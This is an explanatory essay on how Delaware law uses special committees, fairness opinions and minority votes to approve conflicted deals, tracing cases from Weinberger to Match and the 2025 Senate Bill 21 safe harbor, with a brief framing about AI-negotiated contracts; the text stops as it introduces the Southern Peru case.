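# Fairness Opinions and Special Committees, and Whether Approval by Outsiders Could Work for Deals Negotiated by AI

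## Why shareholders let others approve deals for them

When one company buys another, the shareholders of the company being sold have to accept a price they did not negotiate. A large company has thousands of shareholders, and few of them could judge whether the price is good, so companies ask others to judge it for them. US companies commonly do this in two ways. A special committee is a group of directors with no stake in the deal, appointed by the board to negotiate it and to accept or refuse it. A fairness opinion is a letter, usually from an investment bank, stating that the price is fair "from a financial point of view". Lawyers and judges developed most of the practice in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated.

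Shareholders are the principals, meaning that others make the deal in their name and for their benefit. The committee is a delegated ratifier, with a power to approve or refuse the deal that shareholders would otherwise have to exercise themselves. Other principals face the same difficulty when someone negotiates terms for them that are too complicated to check. They include people and firms whose AI systems have negotiated contracts, so the long corporate record is relevant to whether outside approval could work for those contracts too.

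### The cost of an informed vote

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board runs the company, even though, as *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) points out, the investment at risk belongs to the shareholders. A merger is one of the decisions that shareholders vote on, after the board adopts the agreement.

In a hypothetical buyout, a company has 100 million shares and no debt. Its parent company holds 60 million of the shares and the public holds 40 million. The parent offers to buy all the public's shares for $13.00 each in cash, or $520 million in total. A teacher who owns 400 of those shares would receive $5,200.

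A shareholder who wanted to judge a merger herself would begin with the merger agreement. Sawyer (2025), in *Merger Agreements Are Too Long*, a personal essay by a lawyer who has worked on mergers since 2000, recalls that the average public-company agreement ran about 50 pages that year; the average has since more than doubled. Coates (2016), in *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown*, found that agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages over twenty years and that their reading difficulty rose from "grade 20", already postgraduate, to "grade 30". Some of the added length is padding. Sawyer blames drafters who assemble agreements from their competitors' clauses and almost never delete any. She gives the example of the clause that lets a buyer walk away after a "material adverse effect" on the target. Its list of customary exceptions had five entries in a 2009 survey and more than three times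 as many by 2024. But Coates attributes at least about a fifth of the growth to new substantive terms, so a shareholder who skips the boilerplate will sometimes miss something that matters.

The agreement also leaves out the earnings forecasts, which the teacher needs most. A share is worth what the company will earn for its holder, and managers forecast those earnings from internal data that she does not have. At best, she reads a summary after the negotiators have settled the price.

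She has little time to do any of this. The Delaware Code requires only 20 days' notice of a merger vote, with a copy of the agreement or a brief summary of it. A buyer can also make a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from all shareholders. US securities rules have long required these offers to stay open for at least 20 business days. The purpose is to give investors adequate time to evaluate the offer, according to Mondaq's *SEC Grants Exemptive Relief for Shortened Equity Tender Offers*. In April 2026, staff of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cut the minimum to 10 business days for certain all-cash offers, citing advances in technology among their reasons. Dechert's *SEC Halves Minimum Tender Offer Period for Certain Fixed Cash Offers* (2026) lists going-private deals, in which the remaining public shareholders are bought out, among the exclusions.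 A tender offer by the parent in the example would therefore probably still have to stay open for 20 business days.

Suppose, though, that she had the time and could hire the experts. Say that a proper study of the offer costs $100,000 and has one chance in ten of raising the price by $1 a share. For the public holders together the study is worth 0.1 × $1 × 40 million, or $4 million, which is forty times what it costs. For the teacher it is worth 0.1 × $1 × 400, or $40. Only a holder with a million shares, 2.5% of the public's stake, would break even by paying for it alone, and every other holder would collect the same extra dollar for free. (The inputs are invented, but no plausible change to them rescues the teacher.)

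Scholars call the result rational apathy. A Reuters columnist (2025) calculates that an investor in a fund that tracks 500 companies could face 4,500 voting decisions a year if each company puts nine items on its ballot. The documents shareholders receive before a vote, called proxy statements, have also grown. *Towards a New Solution to Retail Investors' Apathy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) reports that Apple's went from 18 pages in 1994 to 90 pages twenty years later.

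Not all shareholders are apathetic. Brav, Cain and Zytnick studied a nearly complete set of US ownership and voting records for retail shareholders, meaning individuals who invest their own money. Turnout rose with the size of the holding and the expected benefit of winning, and fell when voting was more burdensome, much as the arithmetic predicts. Yet some holders with a negligible chance of affecting the result voted anyway, and those who voted punished the managers of poorly performing firms. This kind of monitoring is easier than pricing a merger, because anyone can see that a share price has fallen, while judging whether $13.00 is adequate requires forecasts that few people have seen.

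A large shareholder, such as a pension fund with 2 million of the public shares, would find the $100,000 study worth buying, since its own expected gain is $200,000. But the fund still could not see the internal forecasts, and it could not bargain, because shareholders can only vote yes or no on terms that are already fixed. Shareholders therefore have two separate reasons to delegate: the cost of studying the deal, which a large investor can afford, and the lack of access to forecasts and negotiations, which even a large investor cannot buy.

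### When the buyer already controls the company

If the buyer is an outsider, the directors of the company for sale will usually want a high price, as their shareholders do. A conflicted transaction is a deal in which a director, an officer or a controlling stockholder has an interest that the other shareholders do not share. The parent's offer is a clear example, because each dollar off the offer price per share saves the parent $40 million and costs the public shareholders the same amount. The parent's votes also elect the directors, who appoint the managers, who write the forecasts that anyone would use to judge the price.

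The parent's 60 million shares are also enough to win the vote. H2O's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.*, a chapter in an open online casebook, explains that a merger needs only a simple majority, so the law does not require approval by the minority stockholders (everyone other than the controlling stockholder and its allies). The public holders would receive cash even if they objected, and their only statutory remedy would be appraisal, in which a court sets the "fair value" of their shares.

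A controlling stockholder is a shareholder with enough votes or power to direct the company. A 60% holder clearly qualifies, but control is harder to determine when a shareholder has less than half the votes. According to lawyers at Faegre Drinker (2026), the case law also covers a holder who actually "exercises control over the business affairs of the corporation". *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025) describes a split among judges over how far that idea reaches, with some weighing many sources of influence and accepting control at quite low levels of voting power. The Delaware legislature then adopted a formal definition in its 2025 statute on conflicted deals. Under the statute, a person controls a company by holding a majority of the votes for directors, having the right to cause the election of a majority of the board, or holding at least a third of the votes together with managerial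 authority, where the combination gives power equivalent to a majority holder's. A founder who has 30% of the votes and runs the company day to day, but has no special right to name directors, does not meet this definition.

*Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983, shows how a conflict of interest works in practice. The Signal Companies owned just over half of UOP and wanted the rest. Directors whom Signal had placed on UOP's board studied the purchase for Signal and concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal offered $21. A bank hurriedly produced an opinion that $21 was fair, and Signal's directors never told their colleagues on the UOP board about the study. The minority shareholders then voted. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.*, 2,953,812 minority shares favoured the merger and 254,840 opposed it, which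 is 92% of the shares that voted and 51.9% of all minority shares. The Supreme Court reversed a ruling for the defendants, in large part because of the concealed study. Neither the bank's opinion nor the vote protected the minority, because they did not know about a study that might have changed their votes.

### What the law asks of directors

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, explains that courts generally find a breach of care only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do.

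Delaware judges distinguish between how directors should behave and how closely a court will examine what they did, as in the 2013 *Trados* decision, excerpted in H2O's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*. Two levels of scrutiny matter most here.

The business judgment rule is a presumption in the directors' favour. If they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. A judge applying the rule to the example would not decide whether $13.00 was the right price.

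At the other extreme, entire fairness requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The parent and the directors would have to defend how they arrived at $13.00 as well as the figure itself.

Which of the two standards of review applies depends largely on which approvals the deal has collected. Delaware rewrote the statute governing this in 2025, and Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections* reports that the state's Supreme Court has upheld it. (The state's own guide is out of date and still describes fairness review for major deals with controlling stockholders, whatever the safeguards.) Approval by outsiders may get the shareholders a better deal, but it also shields the people who made the deal from a lawsuit. A parent company that cares only about this protection has good reason to want the approval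 quick and undemanding.

### Negotiating, advising and approving

Negotiating, advising and approving are easy to confuse. A negotiator bargains over terms with the other side. An adviser gives an expert view of those terms to whoever must decide. An approver has the power to stop the deal and decides whether to use it.

A bank that writes a fairness opinion only advises and has no power to stop a deal. Bebchuk and Kahan (1989), in *Fairness Opinions*, describe these opinions as short letters, often accompanied by a presentation to the board. They say directors buy them partly to persuade shareholders, but mainly to satisfy their own duties, because courts give the letters weight. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had breached their duty of care, and stressed that they had not obtained a fairness opinion. Under Delaware's corporate statute, directors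 who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care are also "fully protected". In practice, then, the bank's letter can work as a ratification. Shareholders who read that a well-known bank found the price fair may well take this as a verdict on the deal, even though the bank may have done none of the bargaining and a price can be "fair" without being the best one available.

A special committee both negotiates a deal and approves it. According to EIN Presswire's *Special Committees in Conflict Transactions*, a guide for practitioners, its purpose is to "replicate the dynamics that exist in an arm's-length negotiation", and its members represent only the stockholders who are unaffiliated with the conflicted party. Boards use committees for parent buyouts, management buyouts and other deals with insiders, and the average committee has about three members. A committee that can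 walk away has more bargaining power, but it also ends up judging a deal it negotiated itself. A ratifier in the strict sense takes no part in the bargaining. The Delaware statute allows something closer to that, because it accepts a committee that only oversees the negotiation, provided that the committee can reject the deal.

Even then, the committee can reject the merger but cannot give it final approval. Under section 141, a committee of a modern Delaware company cannot adopt a merger or recommend it to the shareholders. In the example, the committee would therefore report to the full board, the board would adopt the agreement, and the shareholders would vote.

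### Five questions for any ratifier

Whether the party approving a deal protects the principals depends on a few facts about its position. The same facts matter whether that party is a director, a bank or a piece of software.

1. Who chose it? In the example, a board that the parent elected picks the committee. Delaware does not treat a director's nomination by an interested party as proof, on its own, that the director is compromised.

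2. Who pays it? The company pays both the directors and the bank. Bebchuk and Kahan argue that banks have strong incentives to write opinions that satisfy the managers who hire them and negotiate their fees, and some of those fees fall due only if the deal closes.

3. What can it see? UOP's outside directors had a bank's letter and no knowledge of Signal's study. A committee in the example would see whatever forecasts the managers gave it, and would not ordinarily see the parent's private estimate of what the company is worth.

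4. Can it refuse? To protect a deal with a controlling stockholder, a committee must have express authority to reject it. A bank can only withhold its letter, and the directors may then look for another bank.

5. Who checks it? Courts do, if a shareholder sues, but what they can check varies. A judge can establish whether the committee had the power to refuse and whether anyone kept facts from it. Bebchuk and Kahan's complaint about the letters is that banks can reach widely different prices, every one of them defensible, so that it is much easier for a court to confirm that directors obtained an opinion than to show that the opinion was wrong.

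## Deciding which approvals a deal needs

The parent in the example can take its $13.00 offer to a special committee, make the purchase depend on a majority-of-the-minority vote, or do both. A majority-of-the-minority vote passes only if most of the minority stockholders' votes favour the deal. The ordinary merger vote, which the parent can win alone, will not help it in court.

An approval's value to the parent depends on how it would affect a later lawsuit. Without approval by outsiders, the court reviews the deal for entire fairness, and the parent has the burden of proof. An approval might shift that burden, so that the shareholders who sue have to prove the deal unfair. Or it might replace entire fairness with the business judgment rule, in which case a judge can often dismiss the suit on the written complaint, before anyone hands over documents or testifies.

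Early dismissal is worth far more to defendants than a shift in the burden of proof. As an illustration, suppose the plaintiffs say that $15.00 would have been fair, and claim $2 a share on 40 million shares, or $80 million. If they have a 10% chance of winning, the claim costs the parent $8 million on average. If a trial would cost another $4 million to defend, the parent would sensibly settle for anything under $12 million. Shifting the burden matters only when the evidence is nearly balanced. If it cuts the plaintiffs' chances from 10% to 8%, the parent saves $1.6 million, while early dismissal saves nearly all of the $12 million. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), Justice Gary Traynor of the Delaware Supreme Court recounted the history of these rules and called the shift in burden "small consolation" for defendants.

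### From Weinberger to Match

In *Weinberger* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court wrote, "There is no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware." Nobody at UOP had tried to bargain with Signal at arm's length, and the court observed that an independent committee of UOP's outside directors might have changed the result. In response, lawyers began to build committees and minority votes into buyouts, and the court then had to decide what legal effect each should have.

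In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that an informed majority-of-the-minority vote moves the burden of proof to the plaintiffs. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), it held that approval by an independent committee has the same effect and no more. Courts ordinarily defer to boards and to disinterested voters, but a controlling stockholder can compromise the judgment of both, because directors and minority holders know that the controller will still run the company if they refuse the deal.

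*Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), which lawyers call *MFW*, gave a larger benefit to a controller that used both approvals: the business judgment rule would apply to a buyout that met six conditions. The controller had to make the deal depend on both approvals. The committee had to be independent, it had to be free to choose its own advisers and to reject the deal for good, and it had to take proper care in negotiating the price. The minority's vote had to be informed and uncoerced.

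The controller also had to promise both approvals at the start. Otherwise the parent could offer the vote in exchange for the committee dropping a demand for another 50 cents a share, saving itself $20 million.

All of these cases concerned buyouts, and for a decade it was unclear whether a controller needed both approvals in other deals. The test case came from a 2019 transaction in which IAC separated from Match, the dating company it controlled. *Controllers* (2024), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for corporate disputes, ruled in 2022 that the deal satisfied *MFW* and deserved deference. On appeal, the defendants argued that *MFW* applied only to buyouts and that a single approval was enough in other deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument in April 2024. Dechert's *In Long-Awaited Match Decision, Delaware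 Supreme Court Expands MFW Requirements* (2024) explains that the requirement of both approvals now covered every transaction in which a controller stands on both sides and receives a benefit that the other holders do not share. Every member of the committee, not just a majority, also had to be independent.

To see how far *Match* reached, suppose that the parent drops its buyout and instead sells the company a warehouse business worth $40 million for $50 million. Each of the 100 million shares loses 10 cents of value, so the public holders lose $4 million and the teacher with 400 shares loses $40. The parent collects the extra $10 million and loses $6 million on its own shares, for a net gain of $4 million. The public holders lose a tenth of what one dollar off the buyout price would take from them, but a parent can sell its subsidiary something every year. Under *Match*, a committee's approval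 of the warehouse purchase would only have moved the burden of proof. To get the business judgment rule, the parent would also have needed the public holders to approve the purchase in a vote.

### What Senate Bill 21 changed

Many executives and their lawyers thought the courts had gone too far. The loudest was Elon Musk, who, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026), urged business leaders to move their companies' legal homes out of Delaware after a Chancery judge ruled that he could not accept a multibillion-dollar pay package from Tesla. The governor, legislative leaders and lawyers for corporations backed Senate Bill 21, which became law on March 25, 2025.

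The bill rewrote Section 144 of the corporate statute. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the old section concerned whether a conflicted deal was "void or voidable", while the new one limits what a court can do about it. The new section provides a safe harbor, which *Weinberger* had denied to conflicted directors. If a conflicted deal follows the procedure set by the statute, it is protected from damages and court orders on claims for breach of fiduciary duty against directors, officers and controlling stockholders.

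Under the Delaware Code, the required procedure depends on who is on the other side of the deal and whether the public shareholders keep their shares.

A deal with a director or officer who does not control the company needs only one approval, either from a majority of the disinterested directors or from a vote of the disinterested stockholders. Directors who approve it must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal in the board's place.

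If the other side is a controlling stockholder and the company stays public, one approval is again enough, but the conditions are tighter. The board must expressly authorise a committee to negotiate the deal, or oversee its negotiation, and to reject it. The committee needs at least two members, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested (for directors of listed companies, the statute adds a presumption that is hard to rebut). A majority of the committee's disinterested members must then approve or recommend the deal in good faith, on an informed basis and without gross negligence. Alternatively, stockholders can approve the deal in an informed, uncoerced vote. By the time the deal goes to them, its terms must make it conditional on their approval, and a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders must favour it.

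If the controlling stockholder is taking the company private, the deal needs both the committee and the vote. For a public company, a federal securities rule, Rule 13e-3, determines which deals count as going private. Mayer Brown's *Summary Table* (2025) describes the rule as generally covering transactions that end a class of shares' stock-exchange listing or its registration with the regulator. For other companies, the category covers deals with a controller in which all or substantially all of the disinterested holders' shares are bought or cancelled.

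A parent that obtains none of these approvals does not violate Section 144. It can still defend the deal by showing that it was fair to the company and its stockholders. The defendants in *Weinberger* were in roughly this position.

The table applies each regime to the parent's two deals.

| Law | Buyout at $13.00 | Warehouse purchase at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| *Weinberger* (1983) | The parent must prove a fair process and price. | The same. |
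| *Lynch* (1994) | A committee's approval moves the burden of proof, as a minority vote already did. | Probably the same, though the leading cases were buyouts. |
| *MFW* (2014) | Both approvals, promised at the start, bring the business judgment rule. | Lawyers disputed whether one approval was enough. |
| *Match* (2024) | Unchanged. | Both approvals bring the business judgment rule; one only moves the burden. |
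| Senate Bill 21 (2025) | Both approvals bar damages and court orders. | Either approval bars damages and court orders. |

The approvals needed for the warehouse purchase changed most. In 2024, the parent needed a committee and a vote of the public stockholders, but today it needs approval only from two disinterested directors with the right powers.

The buyout still needs both approvals, but the statute is looser than *MFW* on several points. The parent no longer has to promise the vote at the outset, so it can hold the promise back and trade it for a lower price. The statute does not expressly require that the committee choose its own advisers. The vote counts only the shares that are voted, so if holders of 26 million of the public's 40 million shares took part, a little over 13 million votes would approve the deal. If the parent instead uses a tender offer followed by a merger without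 a stockholder meeting, the statute treats every untendered disinterested share as a vote against, so the parent would need more than 20 million shares.

Even when the parent has followed the procedure, shareholders can still ask a court to act if the company violated the merger statute, its charter or its bylaws, and they can sue anyone who knowingly helped directors breach their duties. But under the statute, whatever approvals the deal has, a controlling stockholder, in that capacity, no longer owes damages for carelessness alone. Plaintiffs must instead show disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit.

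The law is less clear on buyouts with only one approval. They fall outside the safe harbor, but *Lynch* might still shift the burden of proof. H2O's *DGCL § 144* (2026), a note in an online casebook, points out that the section is not worded as the only way to cleanse a deal, and that courts have not yet clarified this.

### When a minority holder counts as a controller

The statute sets stricter conditions for a controller than for an ordinary director or officer. A stockholder is a controller if it has a majority of the votes, the right to elect most of the board, or a third of the votes plus managerial authority. The founder with 30% meets none of these tests, so approval by the company's disinterested directors is enough for the safe harbor if the founder offers to buy the whole company. The parent with 60% would need both a committee's approval and a vote of the public stockholders for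 the same purchase.

*In re R1 RCM*, which the Court of Chancery decided on October 28, 2026, shows how a contract can move a holder from the founder's position to the parent's. R1 manages billing and revenue for healthcare providers. A joint venture between the private equity firm TowerBrook and the health system Ascension held 29.4% of R1's outstanding shares and took part in buying the rest. R1's board approved the $8.9 billion deal (Rutz 2026, *Delaware Chancery Keeps $8.9B R1 RCM Buyout Claim Alive*) at $14.30 a share after a process with competing bids, but the parties did not make it conditional on a minority vote. Former stockholders sued, and the joint venture asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing only that it was not a controller.

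The stockholders first argued that the joint venture met the one-third test because its warrants, which are rights to buy new shares, would have lifted its stake to 35.7%. Legal 500's *Delaware's New Safe Harbor Statute* (2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Travis Laster rejected the argument because an unexercised warrant carries no votes. He also refused to count warrants that the joint venture exercised shortly before closing, because the test depends on its voting power while the parties were negotiating and approving the merger.

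The stockholders did better with the board test. An investor agreement let the joint venture nominate a majority of R1's directors and required R1 to use commercially reasonable efforts to elect them. The joint venture argued that it had never nominated a majority and could not have replaced the board in time to influence the sale. Laster held that the right was enough, even if unused, and described the statutory tests as "toggle switches", not "dimmer switches". He left open whether a right to nominate a majority would be enough if the company had no duty to help elect the nominees.

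Before 2025, a holder without general control could still count as a controller if it had controlled the particular deal. The test was hard to meet, but it gave plaintiffs an argument. Legal 500's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds That "Transaction-Specific Control" Has No Place In* (2026) explains that Laster held the new statute does not allow this test. Plaintiffs cannot make a 25% holder into a controller by showing that it dictated one merger. A holder with the right to elect most of the board remains a controller even if it stayed out of the deal. The statute does not address the point directly, so Laster relied on the legislative history, including commentary from two law firms involved in drafting. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, although Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reads a passage in *Rutledge* as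 leaning toward the same view.

So far the R1 plaintiffs have only won the right to continue their case. If they prove their allegations, the joint venture's only defence will probably be to prove that $14.30 was fair, because there was no minority vote. It could have avoided that position by offering the vote or, before the talks began, giving up its nomination right.

### Is one approval enough?

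*Rutledge* was a challenge to the legislature's power to make these changes. Clearway Energy had agreed to buy an asset related to an Idaho wind project from its majority stockholder for $107 million, and the deal closed at $117 million. A committee approved it, but the public stockholders never voted. Under *Match*, the defendants would have faced fairness review, at best with the burden of proof shifted to the plaintiff, but under Senate Bill 21 the committee's approval alone might end the case. Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder, sued six weeks after the governor signed the bill, claiming that Clearway had overpaid. The new rules applied to his deal because they cover past transactions except those already in court by February 17, 2025, the day the bill was introduced.

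Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, which means giving relief where fixed legal rules fall short, and had destroyed a claim he already owned. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. The justices reasoned that his claim stayed in the Court of Chancery and only the standard for reviewing it had changed. According to the law firm Cooley, they also worried that his view would endanger other settled parts of the corporate statute, such as its shortened procedure for some mergers. On retroactivity, they doubted that anyone owns a right to have existing law continue. The court presumes that statutes are valid unless their invalidity is "beyond doubt", so it ruled on the legislature's power and did not decide whether one approval protects shareholders well enough.

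Supporters of the law mostly argue that it makes outcomes more predictable. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents it as an answer to the uncertainty that followed *Match*. The bill's sponsors called it a "course correction" that would bring the courts back into line with rulings from a decade earlier. That claim is only partly convincing, because in the line of Supreme Court cases that Justice Traynor recounted, from *Weinberger* to *Match*, one approval never did more than shift the burden of proof. The statute gives approval by a committee alone much more legal effect than those decisions did.

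Alon-Beck, An and colleagues (2025) made the main case against the law in *Brief of Amici Curiae Corporate Law Academics in Support of Appellant*. They argue that managers and controllers can find unforeseen ways around any rule written in advance, so courts need the freedom to respond to each new manoeuvre. Their chief example is *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), in which managers used a recently enacted section of the corporate statute to shorten the time their opponents had to campaign for votes. The Delaware Supreme Court stopped them, holding that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". The lawyers who filed the brief also represent stockholders in suits that the law may affect, much as many of the law's defenders advise companies. Charles Elson, who signed the brief, also objects to how the law came about. In Bloomberg Government's *Delaware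 High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift*, he predicts that the ruling will encourage more attempts to overturn court decisions through the legislature.

The critics somewhat overstate how much power judges have lost, and the supporters somewhat overstate how much certainty planners have gained, because judges still decide whether a committee acted in good faith and whether voters were informed. In October 2026, for example, the Court of Chancery halted a recapitalization at the software company Cloudflare because it doubted the good faith of the committee that had approved it.

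The better argument for two approvals is that they fail in different ways. A board elected by the parent chooses the committee, and the public shareholders cannot bargain or see the forecasts. Suppose that each check would stop 60% of unfair deals. If their failures were unrelated, 40% of 40%, or 16%, would get past both, so the two together would stop 84%. For the warehouse purchase, the parent can now choose whichever check it expects to be easier to pass.

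In practice the committee's and the voters' failures are related, because a fact that the parent hides may mislead both, as Signal's study did at UOP, so the 84% is an upper limit. A second approval also gives plaintiffs another place to look for a defect. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Fiduciary Duty* describes a $4 billion buyout of EngageSmart, a software company, that had both a committee and a minority vote. In February 2026 the court refused to apply the business judgment rule, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the voters did not know about several conflicts, including a $500 million dividend that the controlling stockholder was to receive after closing. The plaintiffs also alleged that the controller and its longtime banker had shaped the sale process despite the committee.

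## Choosing the committee and giving it power

The parent needs a committee's approval for its $13.00 buyout, and a board that the parent elected decides when to form the committee, who sits on it and what it may do. A mistake in any of these decisions can leave honest and capable members unable to bargain.

### When to form it, and how many members

A board needs a committee when it faces a conflict or can reasonably expect one. EIN Presswire's guide advises against forming one otherwise, because a committee can strain relations on the board and suggest a conflict where none exists. If a single director has a stake in a supply contract, that director can stay out of the decision instead. The buyout is a much clearer case for a committee. It also needs the public holders' votes, and Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, may recommend against a deal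 that had no independent committee or only a passive one.

The committee should exist before anyone discusses the price. The parent chooses when to make its offer, and its bankers may have spent months preparing it. If the company's chief executive has already told the parent that $13.00 sounds reasonable, the committee starts from a figure it had no part in setting.

Delaware judges were wary of one-member committees long before the statute required at least two members, and they said a sole member must be "above reproach". Large committees are expensive and hard to schedule, and they give plaintiffs more people to challenge.

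Suppose there is a 10% chance that a court will later find that any given member has a disabling tie, and that these risks are unrelated. *Match* required every member to be independent, so a committee of two would have failed 19% of the time and a committee of three 27%. The 2025 statute requires approval by a majority of the disinterested members, so an extra member now helps. The chance that fewer than two members are free of disabling ties is 19% for a committee of two and 2.8% for a committee of three.

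### Testing the candidates

Say the company's board has nine directors. Four work for the parent and one is the company's chief executive. The other four are a retired banker who owns 5,000 of the company's shares, a consultant, an investor and a professor.

Financial ties are the easiest to test. A director is not disinterested if he is on both sides of the deal, or if he would gain or lose something material from it that the other shareholders would not. The banker passes because a higher price helps him in the same way it helps the teacher with 400 shares. The consultant fails if the parent will pay her firm a fee when the buyout closes. The parent's four employees also fail because they owe loyalty to the buyer.

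The chief executive is not independent because her vote could affect her career. The Court of Chancery considered a similar case in *Guilbeau v. Footprint* (2026), a dispute over the financing of a packaging company. According to National Law Review, when the court decides whether a suit can go forward, it generally treats an officer as not independent if there is a controlling stockholder or most of the board has a conflict, because the officer could lose her job for voting the wrong way.

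Social and professional ties are harder to judge. The investor sits on another company's board with the parent's chairman and owns small stakes in two start-ups alongside him. According to Mondaq, the Delaware Supreme Court in *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners* (2022) accepted committee members who had personal and professional ties to the controller's principal, partly because they had disclosed those ties at the start. An Indiana appeals court held in 2026 that being "longtime friends" was not enough on its own to disqualify committee members.

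### The presumption in Section 144(d)(2)

If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the 2025 statute probably gives the investor further help. Section 144(d)(2) presumes that a director is disinterested if he is not a party to the deal and the board has determined that he meets the exchange's independence rules. In a deal with a controlling stockholder, such as the parent here, the board must also find him independent of the controller, applying those rules as if the controller were the company.

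Under the statute, this presumption is "heightened", and a plaintiff can rebut it only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does.

The Court of Chancery first applied the presumption in *Ayers v. Foley*, decided on June 15, 2026. A financial company had granted its founder and chairman equity worth $50 million. The plaintiff argued that the directors who approved the grant were too close to him because they served on the boards of his other companies, invested alongside him and owned sports teams with him. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will found these allegations insufficient and dismissed the claims over the grant. She let the claims over the directors' own pay continue,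 because directors have an interest in pay they set for themselves. She also held that the presumption applies outside the safe harbors, whenever a court has to decide whether a director is independent. Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (2026) quotes her calling the test "this exacting standard".

In October 2026, Vice Chancellor Laster made the presumption stronger still in the Cloudflare case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) explains that a judge does not decide afresh whether a director is disinterested. The question is whether a reasonable board could have thought so, and at trial the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it could not. The challenge to two of Cloudflare's committee members failed on this test,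 although one had taught the founders and the other's firm had made billions of dollars by investing in the company. (His order halting the deal rested on the committee's good faith instead.)

This gives the parent influence at two points. The parent elects the board, and the board decides which directors are independent of the parent. The court then defers to that decision.

### One member of two at Coinbase

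Similar ties led to a different result at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A shareholder sued several directors on the company's behalf for selling stock shortly before its price dropped. The board formed a two-member special litigation committee to decide whether the company should pursue the lawsuit. The committee investigated, found no merit in the claims and asked the court to end the case.

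On January 30, 2026, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick denied a special litigation committee's motion to terminate the lawsuit in *Grabski v. Andreessen*. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Special Litigation Committee's Motion To Terminate* describes the ties between one committee member and one of the accused directors. The director had invested in the member's first start-up and sat on the board of the company that later bought it. The venture capital firms in which the two men invested had backed the same companies at least 50 times, and the member and the director's firm exchanged hundreds of emails during the investigation. The member testified that he would have sued the defendants without hesitation, but McCormick found that the relationship still created "an unacceptable risk of bias". Mondaq reports that one compromised member on the two-person committee was enough to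 defeat the motion.

The ties at Coinbase were closer than those in *Ayers*, but the burden of proof also differed. The Coinbase committee had to show there was no real factual dispute about its independence, while the plaintiff in *Ayers* had to overcome a presumption. The Coinbase suit was filed in 2023, too early for the new statute to apply.

The investor on the example board could therefore pass one test and fail the other. The board would do better to leave him off the committee. If the buyout ends up outside the safe harbor, perhaps because the parent hid something from the voters, the parent will want a committee that can pass the Coinbase test.

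### Who elects the judges

The professor's only tie to the parent is that it elected him to the board. The parent holds 60% of the votes, so it also decides whether he stays.

Under Section 144(d)(3), reproduced by Counsel Stack, nomination by an interested party does not by itself count against a director. The rule predates the statute. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court observed that nomination by whoever controls the election is "the usual way a person becomes a corporate director", and that what matters is how the director does the job. If a parent company's votes disqualified a director, its subsidiary could hardly have an independent director.

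Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) that this overlooks incentives. A director who depends on the controller for election and re-election has reasons to go along with the controller and too little reason to protect public investors. They propose that public investors should choose some of the directors, or at least have substantial influence over whether they are elected or kept. These "enhanced-independence" directors would play a key role in reviewing conflicted deals but, according to Bebchuk and Hamdani's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2017), would have no special role in other decisions. In the example, the public investors, who hold 40 million shares, might choose two of the nine directors, and those two would sit on the committee.

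The pool of candidates may also be smaller at companies with a controlling stockholder. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a study of such companies between 2004 and 2017. Those that used their right to opt out of some stock exchange governance rules had fewer independent directors than similar companies that did not.

The main published reply, Strampelli's *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies* (2021), accepts that some directors should answer to public investors and extends the framework by comparing legal systems. The Delaware legislature took the opposite course in 2025. In an interview on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel complained that, outside a buyout, a controller now needs approval only from "two independent directors selected by the controller with this purpose in mind".

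Their account of the incentives is plausible, but it is harder to show that changing who picks the directors would change the outcome. In the best-known Delaware case about a failed committee, two of the four members owed their seats at least partly to investors other than the controller.

### Southern Peru, a committee asked only to evaluate

Southern Peru Copper was a financially healthy, almost debt-free mining company listed in New York. Grupo México, a Mexican holding company, owned 54.17% of its stock and had 63.08% of the votes. Grupo México also owned 99.15% of Minera México, a private mining company that was short of cash. In February 2004, Grupo México proposed that Southern Peru buy its stake in Minera with 72.3 million new shares, worth about $3.05 billion.

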